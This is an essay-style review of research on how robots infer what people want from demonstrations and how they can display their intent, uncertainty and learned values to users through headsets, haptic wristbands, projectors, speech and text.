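Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether it is worse for a robot to assume that a person is teaching when they aren't, or that they aren't when they are. In their example, a robot watches a person walk to a goal along a pavement and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, an ordinary walker uses the grass half the time, while a teacher always uses it to show that it is allowed. Starting from even odds, a literal robot, which assumes the person is just walking, lowers the probability that grass is allowed to one third when it sees them on the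 pavement. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, lowers it to zero, which is unjustified if the person was just walking.

Milli and Dragan prove that the same ranking holds in every game with a shared reward, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. a pedagogic human with a pragmatic robot;
2. a pedagogic human with a literal robot;
3. an ordinary human with a literal robot;
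4. an ordinary human with a pragmatic robot.

The proof follows from the definitions. A pragmatic robot is the best partner for a pedagogic human, and a literal robot is the best partner for an ordinary one. A pedagogic human also does at least as well with a literal robot as an ordinary human does. A robot that wrongly expects teaching therefore never does better than one that fails to expect it from a pedagogic human.

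Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the paths from the coloured-tile experiment. The literal robot inferred the rewards slightly more accurately even from people who were trying to teach, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Part of the reason is that people vary, and the pedagogic model described only 70 percent of the teaching group better than the literal model did. But when they simulated this mixture of people, the pragmatic robot was still more accurate, so real teachers must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

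A model in which people mix teaching with ordinary behaviour predicted participants' actions much better than a model of either alone, but it didn't improve the robot's inferences about the reward.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) defends the pragmatic robot with a case in which literal inference leaves the user powerless. A person and a robot are building a shape from four blocks, and two are already stacked. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth.

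Suppose the person wants the wide shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 0.2. The person puts the third block at the side. According to the literal robot's model, someone who wanted the tall shape would do the same half the time, so the probability of the wide shape rises only to 0.33. The robot then puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. Had the person put the third block on top instead, the wide shape would also have been impossible. Whenever the robot's initial probability for the wide shape is below one third, nothing the person does will produce it.

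A pragmatic robot expects a person who wants the tall shape to put the block on top, because that placement is unambiguous. A block at the side therefore means the wide shape, and the robot can be certain of this if the person chooses perfectly. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that interpreting people this way gives them more control over the outcome, even when the robot's model of them is inaccurate.

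The same example also shows the danger that concerned Milli and Dragan. A person who wants the tall shape and isn't thinking about the robot will put the block at the side half the time. The pragmatic robot will then build the wide shape, whereas the literal robot would have built the tall one. The pragmatic robot gives more control to people who know how it interprets them, but can take control away from others. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only in simulation, so we don't know how many users are in each group. Until someone finds out, a literal robot seems the safer default, unless the user has said something like "watch how I do this".

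### Whether people know what the robot believes

In the simulated kitchen, the human's choices depend on the robot's belief, but a real user can't see that belief. Fisac and colleagues assume that people can work it out from the robot's behaviour, and they treat errors as extra randomness in people's choices. Random errors would mostly cancel out over time, but if a user always assumes that the robot has understood, the errors will all be in the same direction and won't cancel out.

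A robot that expects people to teach it can become more confident in a mistaken belief. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to "this user cares only about speed" and 0.4 to "this user cares about the laptop", and the second is true. It assumes that a user who cares about the laptop would notice its mistake and object 80 percent of the time, while one who cares only about speed would object 10 percent of the time. The user says nothing, so the robot lowers the probability that the user cares about the laptop to 0.13. But if the user could not see the mistake, both kinds of user would have been equally likely to stay silent, and the probability should have stayed at 0.4.

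This is the main argument for having the robot communicate with the person through displays and speech. A person can't deliberately correct a belief they can't see. If a screen had shown the robot's belief, the user's silence would have been real evidence of agreement. (The next section covers what such a display should contain.)

Without a display, people use a robot's behavior to judge what it has learned, and this can mislead them badly. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. It classifies each study by how often the robot updated what it knew, from never to continuously, and by how often it appeared to the teacher to do so. In some of the studies, the robot learned nothing during the interaction, but its gaze and scripted responses made it look attentive. Teachers exaggerated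 their movements and adjusted their timing in response, although none of this could affect what the robot did later.

*Robots Show Us How to Teach Them* (Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues, 2014) reports a user study in which a robot's feedback changed how people demonstrated movements to it. According to Dallas and colleagues, the robot's gaze suggested that it was learning continuously, when it wasn't updating its knowledge at all. Such teachers are clearly trying to help the learner, which supports the idea that people want to inform robots. But they are responding to what the robot appears to believe, not what it actually believes, so a pragmatic robot would misread them.

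Feedback on what a robot has learned seems to help people teach it. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) had 150 people teach a virtual robot a puzzle by choosing sets of three tokens. The teachers also wrote down what they meant to teach. One set was meant to teach "different shapes and colors", but it contained three colours and only two shapes, so the robot learned only about colours. A language model compared the stated intention with what the robot had learned, and the system gave feedback based on the mismatch, which worked significantly better than feedback on the robot's performance or no feedback.

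Teachers also need to know how the robot learns, because good intentions and a successful demonstration may not be enough. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, studied 20 novices who each gave a robot arm 30 successful demonstrations per task. Ten of them first practised with a headset that showed them a consistent path, grip angle and speed. The other ten did the same amount of practice without this guidance. Nobody had guidance while giving the demonstrations that the robot learned from. The robot's success rates were:

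| Task | Trained teachers | Untrained teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting the block used in training | 75% | 15% |
| Lifting a different block | 91% | 25% |
| Putting two objects in a bowl, in order | 55% | 0% |
| Picking up fruit, two months later | 85% | 46% |

The robot learned by copying movements rather than inferring rewards, so it needed demonstrations that were alike. The varied, looping paths that helped the algorithm in the coloured-tile experiment would probably have made it learn less well. Dallas and colleagues describe the opposite problem in other systems, where teachers gave redundant demonstrations because they couldn't see what the robot had already learned. Users can hardly guess which kind of robot they have, but the lasting effect of the training suggests they can learn how to teach it.

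When people guess how a robot learns, many seem to imagine that it understands explanations. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people videos of a cleaning robot and a robot arm at different stages of training, and asked how they would help. Besides rewards, corrections and demonstrations, participants proposed giving the robot a map, telling it the goal, or removing some of the vases in its way. The robots in the videos learned only by trial and error from numerical rewards, so they couldn't have used a map or a stated goal. Because the participants never taught a robot, the study shows how people would like to help but not what they do when a robot fails to respond.

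### Whether people and robots share conventions

Even a user who wants to teach and can see the robot's belief needs a signal that both sides understand. Fisac and colleagues imagine a human with a blue button and a red button, and a robot that can pick up a blue or a red object. Most people would expect the blue button to mean the blue object, but the opposite convention works just as well. If the human knows the robot fetches the red object when they press the blue button, they will press blue to get the red object, and the robot will be right to bring it.

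Both conventions are stable, since neither player gains by switching alone. If the human follows one and the robot the other, every request fails. Both conventions solve the equations, so the equations can't determine which one a new user will follow. A simulation avoids the problem by giving both players the same solution.

People usually settle such cases by choosing the option that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Two people who have to meet but haven't agreed on a time might both choose noon. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac find a focal point in the task itself. Their robot starts from what a person would do when building alone, which is enough for it to interpret a block at the side as meaning the wide shape. The method works because placing a block changes which shapes are possible.

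A light or vibration has no effect on the task, so the user can't infer its meaning from what it does. If the arm's handle vibrates as the cup approaches the laptop, the user might take it as a warning, a request for help or a sign that the robot has understood. Designers can use familiar associations, such as red for stop or a vibration that gets stronger as the distance shrinks. But these hints are weaker than a shared language, since a strong vibration could still mean either "too close" or "I know this matters".

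Words and pointing have a great advantage for teaching robots because users already know how to use them. The advantage is greatest for identifying objects and places, since even words seldom convey an exact trade-off.

Waiting is especially ambiguous. In the kitchen example, it indicated that the goal was soup, but Hilpert and colleagues found that people also wait deliberately to let a robot explore, to test what it has learned, or because it is doing well. One participant waited only because they had run out of ideas. A robot that treats every pause as a message about the goal will often be wrong.

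A robot could learn a user's convention by including the convention in its belief. Suppose it is 90 percent sure that blue means blue, and assumes that people press the wrong button 5 percent of the time. The user presses blue, receives the blue object and hands it back. The robot's confidence that blue means blue falls to 32 percent, so the next time the user presses blue, it will bring the red object. But the user may also have switched buttons, in which case the next request fails too, as when two people in a corridor keep stepping to the same side. The robot can avoid this by keeping its convention fixed and telling the user in words what each button means.

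## What a robot has to show for people to know its beliefs

A user's silence counts as agreement only if the user can see what the robot believes. The easiest thing for the arm with the cup to display is where the cup is going, but this can leave out most of what the user needs to know. Suppose the robot gives the upper shelf a probability of 0.55 and the lower shelf 0.45, and draws a line in the user's headset from the gripper to the upper shelf. The user wants the upper shelf, so they turn to something else.

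The robot would have drawn the same line if its belief had been 0.99 rather than 0.55. The difference matters if the user's sleeve then brushes the joystick and nudges the arm down. That movement is 1.5 times as likely from someone who wants the lower shelf, so a belief of 0.55 falls to 0.45 and the arm heads for the lower shelf while nobody is watching. A belief of 0.99 would barely change.

### Intent, inference and values

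*Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (Mullen, Mosier and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a robot's intent from its inference. Intent is what the robot is about to do, such as moving to the upper shelf. Inference is everything it has concluded about the goal, including the alternatives and its uncertainty. If a robot arm had inferred that the goal was the upper shelf with 55 percent probability and the other shelf with 45 percent, it would have to draw lines to both shelves and label them with those probabilities to show its inference.

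Even then, the user couldn't tell how much delay the robot would accept to keep the cup away from the laptop. That depends on the weights in its reward function, which are its current estimate of the user's values.

| What the robot shows | Example | What the user still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | A line to the upper shelf | That the lower shelf is almost as likely |
| Inference about the goal | Lines to both shelves, marked 55% and 45% | How the robot weighs speed against clearance |
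| Values | "I'd take 3 seconds longer to stay 30 centimetres farther from the laptop" | How sure the robot is of that trade-off |

The last row matters because the robot can be uncertain about values too. It might assign a probability of 0.7 to the user being willing to wait a tenth of a second per centimetre, and 0.3 to their being willing to wait a full second. If it displayed only the more likely figure, it would hide this uncertainty from the user, as the single line to the shelf did.

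### What people gather from watching

*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia et al., 2023) distinguishes implicit communication, which is what people learn from a robot's ordinary behaviour, from explicit signals, which the robot produces to inform them. Many learning methods involve implicit communication even if their designers never planned it, because the person keeps seeing the robot's latest attempt.

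A robot's questions can be informative in the same way. If the arm shows the user two paths and asks which is better, the user may conclude that it is unsure about whatever differs between them. *Here's What I've Learned* (2022) points out that robots usually choose the questions that will teach them the most, but these can seem arbitrary or misleading to the person answering. It proposes choosing questions that also reveal what the robot has learned. For example, if both paths pick up a chair leg correctly but carry it to different places, this suggests that the robot knows how to grasp the leg but not where to put it.

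Habibian and colleagues note that researchers try to make robots learn from as few demonstrations and answers as possible, but that a person who is less involved has fewer chances to see what the robot has learned.

Their review ends with an experiment that shows how much people can miss when they have only the robot's motion to go on. Twelve participants taught an arm to attach the legs of a small chair. The researchers had trained it on a few examples in advance, so it began with an incomplete idea of the task. When it went wrong, participants could take hold of it and move it to the right position, and it retrained on each correction. Every participant worked under three conditions:

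- with the arm's motion alone;
- with a monitor beside the arm, which showed a simulated arm and coloured spheres at the points it had learned to reach, green if it was confident and red if it was unsure;
- with a headset that placed markers for the same points in the real scene, and an inflatable wristband that squeezed when the arm approached a point it was unsure about.

With motion alone, participants misread which leg the robot was working on 35 percent of the time. In one case, the robot was reaching for the left-most leg and the participant "corrected" the arm by moving it to the right-most one. The robot then learned something false about a step it wasn't trying to perform. With either display, participants identified the correct leg in every trial.

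The displays also improved what the robot learned. It made smaller errors in reaching for and placing the legs than it did with motion alone, and the errors were smaller with the headset and wristband than with the monitor (p < .001). Participants still gave the monitor the highest preference ratings. They trusted the robot significantly more with the monitor than with motion alone, but the difference between the headset and wristband and motion alone wasn't significant. Several found the headset heavy and uncomfortable, although others disliked looking away from the robot to check the monitor.

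It isn't clear why the headset and wristband led to smaller errors. Participants always knew which leg the robot was working on in both conditions, so the advantage must have come from something else, perhaps from seeing the exact point in the real scene. The experiment moved the markers and added the wristband at the same time, so it can't separate their effects.

All the explicit signals in this study were limited. A red sphere showed the participant that the robot was unsure about a point, but not which other points it was considering.

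### Previewing a movement

Other researchers have used headsets to show a robot's planned movement before it happens. In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017) asked 32 people to judge whether a robot arm would hit any blocks on a table. In one condition, a headset showed the planned movement as a series of blue virtual arms over the real table. In another, a monitor showed the same arms in a 3D scan of the scene, which participants could rotate with a mouse. In a third, participants watched the real arm move and pressed a button to stop it if they expected a collision.

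| Condition | Correct judgements | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the real arm | 60% | Not comparable |
| Monitor | 66% | 19.4 seconds |
| Headset | 76% | 12.0 seconds |

People judged movements significantly more accurately with the headset than with the monitor or no display, while the monitor wasn't significantly better than no display. Judgements also took 38 percent less time with the headset than with the monitor. (The paper describes this as a 62 percent decrease, but 62 percent is the share of the time that remained.) Even with the headset, people misjudged about a quarter of the movements.

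In *Mixed Reality as Communication Medium for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Macciò, Carfì and Mastrogiovanni, 2022), a robot passed parts and tools to a person assembling a wooden chair, and a hologram of the robot performed each movement three seconds before the real robot did. A pilot study with 12 people suggests that this preview made the collaboration smoother and more natural.

In both studies, the robot had to show only its intent. Macciò and colleagues' robot followed a fixed list of actions, and Rosen and colleagues prepared the 14 movements in advance. Neither robot had to work out what the person wanted. A preview of the robot's intent can warn the user that the cup is about to pass too close to the laptop, but it can't show whether the robot has misunderstood their values or has no better path.

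### Showing which objects the robot is considering

A display can show which objects a robot is still considering by marking all of them. In *A Comparison of Visualisation Methods for Disambiguating Verbal Requests in Human-Robot Interaction*, Sibirtseva, Karaoguz and colleagues (2018) had a robot highlight every Lego block that matched the user's description so far. After the user said "the red one", it highlighted all the red blocks, and the user could narrow the set by adding a shape. If the remaining blocks were identical, the robot numbered them.

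Twenty-nine participants tried the system with a headset, a monitor and a projector that lit up the blocks on the table. The type of display did not significantly affect how long requests took, but the average time fell with practice, from 20.6 seconds in the first round to 14.4 in the third. Participants made mistakes in about 1 percent of turns with the projector, 2 percent with the monitor and 4 percent with the headset, whose narrow field of view sometimes made them lose track of the whole table. They found the headset the most engaging, but 25 of the 29 preferred the projector.

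The comparison shows that a headset isn't always the best place for visual information, even though it did well in the collision study. On a flat table with nothing hidden, a projector can show the information in the real scene, and users don't have to wear anything. The study can't show how much the highlighting helped, because every condition had it. A hidden person interpreted the speech, so the study also couldn't test whether a display helps users notice when a robot has misheard them.

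Highlighting also makes all the candidates look equally likely. A robot that assigned two cups probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 would highlight both, and so would one that assigned them 0.95 and 0.05, unless it used a cut-off to drop the less likely cup.

### Showing probabilities and asking for help

Mullen and colleagues display the probability the robot assigns to each possible goal. A person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot tries to work out the person's goal and help. The arm's movement combines the person's command, weighted at 60 percent, with the robot's assistance, weighted at 40 percent. The robot starts with a list of possible goals and updates its belief in each one using the Boltzmann formula and Bayes' rule. It counts only the person's commands as evidence, so it can't become more confident just by observing its own assistance.

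The person wears a headset that shows a path to each likely goal, with spheres for the gripper's positions and arrows for its orientation. Paths are completely transparent if the robot assigns their goals a probability near zero, and change from dull grey to bright orange as the probability rises. At the start of the cup task, the person would see several similar paths toward the shelves, and one would become more prominent as the robot learned.

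This works only while the user is looking at the robot. Mullen and colleagues call the headset display passive because it informs people only when they look for the information. So they add an active signal, a wristband that can squeeze the wrist and vibrate at six points around it. The robot has to decide when to use the wristband and what to ask for.

It uses the wristband in critical states, where acting on its current belief could be much worse than acting on the true goal. The rule is:

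C(s) = the sum over every goal g of b(g) × (Q_g(s, a_g) − Q_g(s, a_r))

Here b(g) is the robot's belief in goal g, a_g is the best action for that goal, and a_r is the action the robot would choose on its own. Q_g measures how good an action in state s is for goal g. In the experiment, Q_g was minus the squared distance between the gripper and the goal after the action. When C exceeds a set threshold, the robot asks for help.

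For example, suppose the two shelves are 40 centimetres apart, the gripper is at a height midway between them, and it moves 10 centimetres per step. The values of C are:

| Horizontal distance to the shelves | Belief in the two shelves | C |
|---|---|---|
| 100 centimetres | 0.50 and 0.50 | 40 |
| 10 centimetres | 0.50 and 0.50 | 247 |
| 10 centimetres | 0.95 and 0.05 | 35 |

With a threshold of 100, the robot would ask only in the second case. In the first, moving straight ahead is nearly as good as heading directly for either shelf, so the robot doesn't need to ask. In the third, it has to choose now but is already fairly sure. Under a rule based only on doubt, the robot would have interrupted the user needlessly in the first case.

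The robot chooses what to ask for by calculating the expected information gain of each prompt. Alternating vibrations at the top and bottom of the wrist ask the user to move the arm up or down, and vibrations at the left and right ask for a sideways movement. A third pattern circles the wrist. If the robot considers the two shelves equally likely and the user always responds correctly, the vertical prompt provides 1 bit of information. The sideways prompt provides none if both goals are directly ahead. The calculation assumes that users will follow the prompt, although in the experiment they could move the arm however they liked.

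Ten people tested the system. They used the arm for four tasks: placing a cup, steering around an obstacle, sorting a bottle of glue onto a shelf, and repeating the shelf task with a robot that forgot what it had learned halfway through. Meanwhile, they played a game in which they scored points by keeping a mouse pointer on a moving target. The robot and the game were at right angles, so participants couldn't watch both at once. Everyone tried four kinds of feedback:

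| Condition | How the robot showed its beliefs | How it asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | On the screen used for the game | A text alert |
| Headset | Coloured paths in the real scene | It didn't |
| Wristband | It didn't | Squeezes and vibrations |
| Headset and wristband | Coloured paths in the real scene | Squeezes and vibrations |

Participants spent less time operating the joystick and taught more efficiently with both the headset and the wristband than in any other condition (p < .01 for both measures). They also preferred this combination. Teaching time with the headset alone did not differ significantly from teaching time with the screen (p = .55) or the wristband (p = .93). Mullen and colleagues had expected the headset to minimise teaching time, because users could see when the robot had understood.

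Participants scored higher in the game with the wristband than without it, whether or not they also had the headset (p < .01). Adding the headset made no significant difference (p = .65). An alert they could feel apparently let participants stop monitoring the robot. The screen condition gave its alerts as text, and game scores there were lower.

The two main results are less independent than they look. Mullen and colleagues define teaching efficiency as the robot's final belief in the right goal divided by the time the person spent on the joystick. If the robot reaches a belief of 0.9 after 10 seconds of teaching, the efficiency is 0.09 per second, but if it takes only 6 seconds, the efficiency is 0.15. Reducing teaching time therefore raises efficiency even if the robot ends up no better informed.

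The study did not test a screen combined with the wristband. Since the headset alone did no better than the screen, Mullen and colleagues suggest that this cheaper combination might perform about as well as the headset with the wristband, provided users can easily see the screen while they operate the robot. Until someone tests it, the study is good evidence for combining a visual display with an alert through touch, but not for putting the display in a headset.

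The robot's beliefs were also easy to show. It chose among four or eight goals that it knew in advance, and it could draw a path for each. In the obstacle task, it chose between going through, left, right or above, but did not estimate how much extra distance the user would accept.

### Explaining a reward function

To show its values, a robot has to communicate a reward function, which can't be drawn as a line on a table. Sanneman and Shah (2023) named this problem in *Transparent Value Alignment*, also the title of Sanneman's doctoral thesis from the same year. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) argues that people can teach a robot more efficiently when they can see where its understanding of their reward function is incomplete.

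The robot arm could convey its beliefs by listing its weights, such as 5 for distance from the laptop and 2 for speed. It could instead show the user a few sample trips and leave them to work out the weights. Or it could group similar considerations and say "I keep well away from electronics".

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared a broad range of ways to explain reward functions of different complexity to people. Reward functions with more features were harder to understand and increased participants' workload. Giving people direct information about the reward worked well at every level of complexity, but workload rose when they received all or nearly all of it. Grouping features (abstraction) was the next most effective approach. With complex reward functions, it also reduced workload and participants rated it more highly.

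This suggests the arm should state its weights directly when there are only a few and group them as the list grows. It is also a reason not to rely on sample trips alone, which leave the weights ambiguous.

Deciding what to group involves a trade-off, which Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, describe mathematically. They look for the description that maximises:

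informativeness − λ × complexity

Complexity is how many bits of information the description retains about the features, and informativeness is how many it retains about the reward. A larger λ produces a simpler description.

Suppose the arm passes eight kinds of object equally often. Four are electronic, with penalties close to 5 for coming too near, and four are kitchen items, with penalties close to 1. Giving each object its own label takes 3 bits. Using two labels, "electronics" and "kitchen items", takes only 1 bit and loses very little information about the penalties. But if the robot grouped the laptop with the four kitchen items and reported the group's average penalty, the user would think the laptop's penalty was about 1.8 when it was close to 5. Sanneman and colleagues call this kind of error "distortion".

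They tested whether complexity and distortion match what people experience, using one task about navigating a grid and another about collecting coloured samples. In both tasks, complexity was correlated with participants' workload, and distortion was correlated with how well they understood the features of the reward. In the grid task but not the other, distortion was also correlated with a measure of understanding based on the agent's behaviour. The coloured samples needed more complicated pictures, so the problem there may have been how the researchers drew the explanation rather than what it contained.

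Calculations like these could help a designer choose a good summary for a particular user, but they start from a reward function the robot already has. They don't show the user which parts of that function the robot is unsure about.

### Naming the doubt

A robot can name only the part of its reward function that it is unsure about. In Merker and colleagues' method, the robot names the feature that the user probably neglected in their demonstrations, for example by saying "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. A neglected feature tends to vary more between demonstrations, so the robot finds it by comparing each feature's variation with that in simulated demonstrations, some of which account for the feature and some of which ignore it.

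Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm carrying a mug. The researchers told them to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and people. Before asking for new demonstrations, the robot either gave no guidance, performed the movement it currently rated best, or named the feature. The researchers chose the feature in advance, so the robot always named the right one.

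Participants who had watched the robot's movement often misidentified the feature it was unsure about. Those who heard a sentence naming the feature mostly reported concentrating on it in their demonstrations. The difference between intent and inference also applies to values, because the movement showed people what the robot would do but they needed the sentence to know what it was unsure about.

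The robot's reward function improved only after the robot had named the feature. The function's score then rose by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst and best available paths. The score fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after the performance. The differences are statistically significant but small.

Most of the gain seems to have come from how the robot used the demonstrations. After naming the laptop, it assumed that the new demonstrations were mainly about the laptop and weighted them accordingly. Without that weighting, its score fell by 0.017 even after naming the feature. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. In a real home, however, the robot could justify the weighting only if it had told the user what to concentrate on. The sentence helped both sides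 by establishing what the next demonstration was about.

Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce workload, perhaps because participants still had to guide the same arm through the same movement. Five people preferred the explanation, five the performance and two no guidance. One who preferred the performance found it easier to make a small change to an existing path than to start from an abstract statement.

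### Scores and confidence figures

A single number would be simpler than an explanation. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), people who design reward functions chose between candidates, with or without a score for how well each matched a set of preferences. Without the score, they made the better choice 65 percent of the time, and more than half did no better than chance. With it, they made the better choice 93 percent of the time and their workload fell. Adding a visual display raised accuracy only to 95 percent, but 73 percent of participants liked that version best, and a common complaint was that the score wasn't enough by itself.

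A score like this depends on having the person's preferences to compare with. A household robot is usually still learning those preferences, so the best it can offer is its own confidence. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Evaluating the Objective and Subjective Impacts of xAI* (2022) compared several forms of explanation for people working with computer agents. It highlights the shortcomings of confidence scores and the benefits of counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have happened under different conditions. If the arm says "I'd have taken the direct route if the detour had been more than 3 seconds longer", its user can see the trade-off and say whether 3 seconds is right, whereas "I am 73 percent sure" gives them nothing to correct.

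(The explanations in the Scout Exploration Game also convey values, and a later section covers what players learned from them.)

### Choosing which belief to state

A robot that reported every belief would soon annoy its user. Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *GOMA*, propose that a robot should speak only if the information would change what the person does. The name stands for goal-oriented mental alignment, and the method has four steps:

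1. The robot estimates what the person believes about the surroundings, partly by simulating what they could have seen.
2. It predicts what they will do, given those beliefs and their likely goal.
3. For each fact it could share, it predicts what they would do if they knew it.
4. It measures the difference between the two predictions and subtracts a cost for speaking. It shares the fact with the highest result, or stays silent if no result is above zero.

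The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the robot has seen that the upper shelf is full, but the user hasn't. The robot predicts that the user will carry the next cup there with probability 0.9, but that this would fall to 0.1 if the user knew the shelf was full. The divergence is 1.76. If the penalty for speaking is 0.5, mentioning the full shelf scores 1.26, so the robot speaks. Telling the user that the forks are in the drawer wouldn't change where they take the cup, so it scores −0.5 and the robot doesn't mention it.

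The robot uses the same calculation to decide whether to ask the person for information, except that it considers how the answer would change its own plan. Ying and colleagues tested the method in the cooking game Overcooked and in a household simulator, with simulated and human partners. It improved cooperation more than the alternatives, including an assistant based on a large language model, and human partners rated it more highly. The researchers found that the language models of the time often produced redundant or unsuitable messages.

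The rule would work well in the example at the start of this section if it were applied to the arm's beliefs about its user. A user who knew that the robot was only 55 percent sure of the upper shelf would stay and help, so the robot should tell them. If the robot were 99 percent sure, the user would leave whether or not it told them, so it can stay silent.

But a robot using the current method would never tell them about the 55 percent. The method covers beliefs about physical surroundings, such as where an object is, and the robot shares only those it is almost certain of. When in doubt, it can ask a question if it thinks the person knows the answer, but it can't volunteer that it is unsure. The measure also counts every change of plan as equally useful, so the divergence could be large even if a remark only made the user switch between two equally good routes across the kitchen.

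### What is hard to show

All these methods require the robot to express its beliefs in a form people understand. A list of four goals is easy to display, but a reward function with dozens of weights isn't, because people struggle to absorb all of it and any grouping of the weights hides differences that may later matter. The robot's uncertainty is even harder to display. If its estimates of two weights depend on each other, showing each estimate separately could suggest combinations that the robot has already ruled out. For example, it may have learned that the user cares a great deal about either the laptop or the table, but not both.

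Reasons are also difficult to convey. A user who sees the arm take a detour may want to know whether it is avoiding the laptop, copying an earlier demonstration or allowing for an unreliable sensor. Habibian and colleagues write that interfaces need to communicate reasons, uncertainty and features of a policy, among other things, and expect this to take several channels. A wristband can signal that the robot is unsure, but it can hardly convey why. Language can convey the reason, but a program that composes an explanation after the movement may produce a plausible reason that had no influence on it.

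A robot's beliefs are hardest to show when they are spread across a neural network with thousands of parameters or more. The robot may have no list of goals to attach probabilities to, so a display would have no goals to colour orange. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (2023) notes that a learned reward is difficult to verify when the robot represents it in a form people can't inspect.

The robot in the chair experiment got around this by training several networks and treating their disagreement as doubt. This is practical, but agreement doesn't prove that the networks are right. Suppose the laptop was on the left side of the table in every demonstration. All the networks might learn to avoid the left side instead of the laptop. They would agree, so the markers would be green, and the user would have no warning until someone moved the laptop to the right.

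A learning robot also has to update its display as its beliefs change. After a correction, the user needs to know whether the robot has learned the right lesson. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) observes that researchers have paid much more attention to how agents learn from people than to how people can tell whether their feedback helped. If the arm makes one successful trip past the laptop, the user still can't tell whether it has learned to avoid the laptop or just to repeat that path. The arm could show what it would now do with the laptop on the other side of the table, and how that differs from what it would have done before the correction.

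## Channels that repeat, divide or contradict a message

After a correction, the arm could draw its new path round the laptop in the user's headset, describe the path aloud, or do both. Doing both takes more of the user's attention, so the second channel has to add something. What it can add depends on how the robot arranges the message:

| Arrangement | Example with the cup | Possible benefit |
|---|---|---|
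| The same content on several channels | The robot says "upper shelf" and a screen shows the same words | The user gets the message even if they miss one channel |
| Different content on each channel | A headset shows the path, and a wristband vibrates when the robot is unsure | The user gets more information without overloading one sense |
| A main channel with a supporting one | The robot says "I'm taking it to the upper shelf" and points there | The user finds the right shelf sooner |

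The CARE scheme calls sending the same content twice "redundancy", a term applied here to the robot's messages. Habibian and colleagues describe a navigation interface that gave identical information through virtual reality, sound and touch. Vision was the most effective single channel, but all three together worked better.

### Matching content to a sense

Habibian and colleagues also report that continuous information, such as a planned path, suits vision, while occasional alerts suit sound or touch. A picture can show where every point of a path lies in the scene, which would take a long time to describe in words. An alert has little content but has to arrive at the right moment, when the user may be looking elsewhere. People can hear a sound whichever way they face, and a wristband is always in contact with the skin. The study that combined a headset with a wristband divided information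 between them in this way.

The rule has exceptions. Touch is the best channel for forces, which are continuous, but it can also convey location. Habibian and colleagues describe a robot arm with inflatable displays wrapped around its joints. The displays swelled wherever the robot was unsure how to move, so a person guiding the arm could feel which joint needed guidance.

Sounds also work poorly as alerts if they have to convey too much, since they can signal when to act much more easily than where to look. *Help or Hindrance* (2025) reports pilot studies of a robot that assisted medical teams. Sounds seemed useful for fast, repetitive actions such as chest compressions, but when participants had to find an object or give a drug, they couldn't tell from a sound what the robot was recommending.

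Dividing a message can help even when both parts use the same sense. In *Projecting Robot Intentions Through Visual Cues* (Sonawani, Zhou and Ben Amor, 2023), 22 people sorted twelve cubes on a table while a robot arm sorted six others. A projector marked the cube the robot would take next, showed a virtual robot moving one second ahead of the real one, did both, or did neither. Participants finished an average of 7.1 seconds after the robot when nothing was projected and 1.2 seconds after it when both cues were shown. They also reported 37 percent less mental demand with both cues.

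The two cues together weren't significantly faster than either one alone, but they significantly reduced mental demand compared with the marker alone. Sonawani and colleagues suggest that the marker showed where the robot was going and the virtual robot showed how it would get there, which may be why adding a cue didn't increase perceived effort.

A trade-off such as "3 seconds for 30 centimetres" is neither a path nor an alert, so the rule doesn't assign it to a sense. Words can state the trade-off exactly, and a picture of the two routes could show what 30 centimetres looks like.

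### Repeating a message

Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, compared four channels on the same robot, a four-legged Spot from Boston Dynamics. They made 78 videos of about ten seconds each, in which the robot met a pedestrian at a crossing, turned, passed someone or started to move. It signalled its next action in one or more of these ways:

- body language, such as leaning into a turn or crouching to give way;
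- lights;
- text on a display, such as "TURNING LEFT";
- a synthetic voice speaking the same phrases.

Each of the 210 online participants watched ten videos. After each video, they chose the robot's next action from six options and rated their confidence and their trust in the robot from 1 to 7.

| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body language | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Voice | 82% |
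| Text | 88% |

Without a signal, participants did about as well as chance. Text and voice had an advantage in this test because a participant who had just read "TURNING LEFT" only had to find "Turn Left" among the options.

Adding a matching signal to lights, voice or text didn't improve accuracy. Confidence was highest when two of these channels agreed, at about 6.1 compared with 4.7 without a signal. This is a little worrying, because people who become more confident without becoming more accurate will probably check the robot less often. Body language tripled accuracy but lowered confidence to 4.2. Differences in trust weren't statistically significant.

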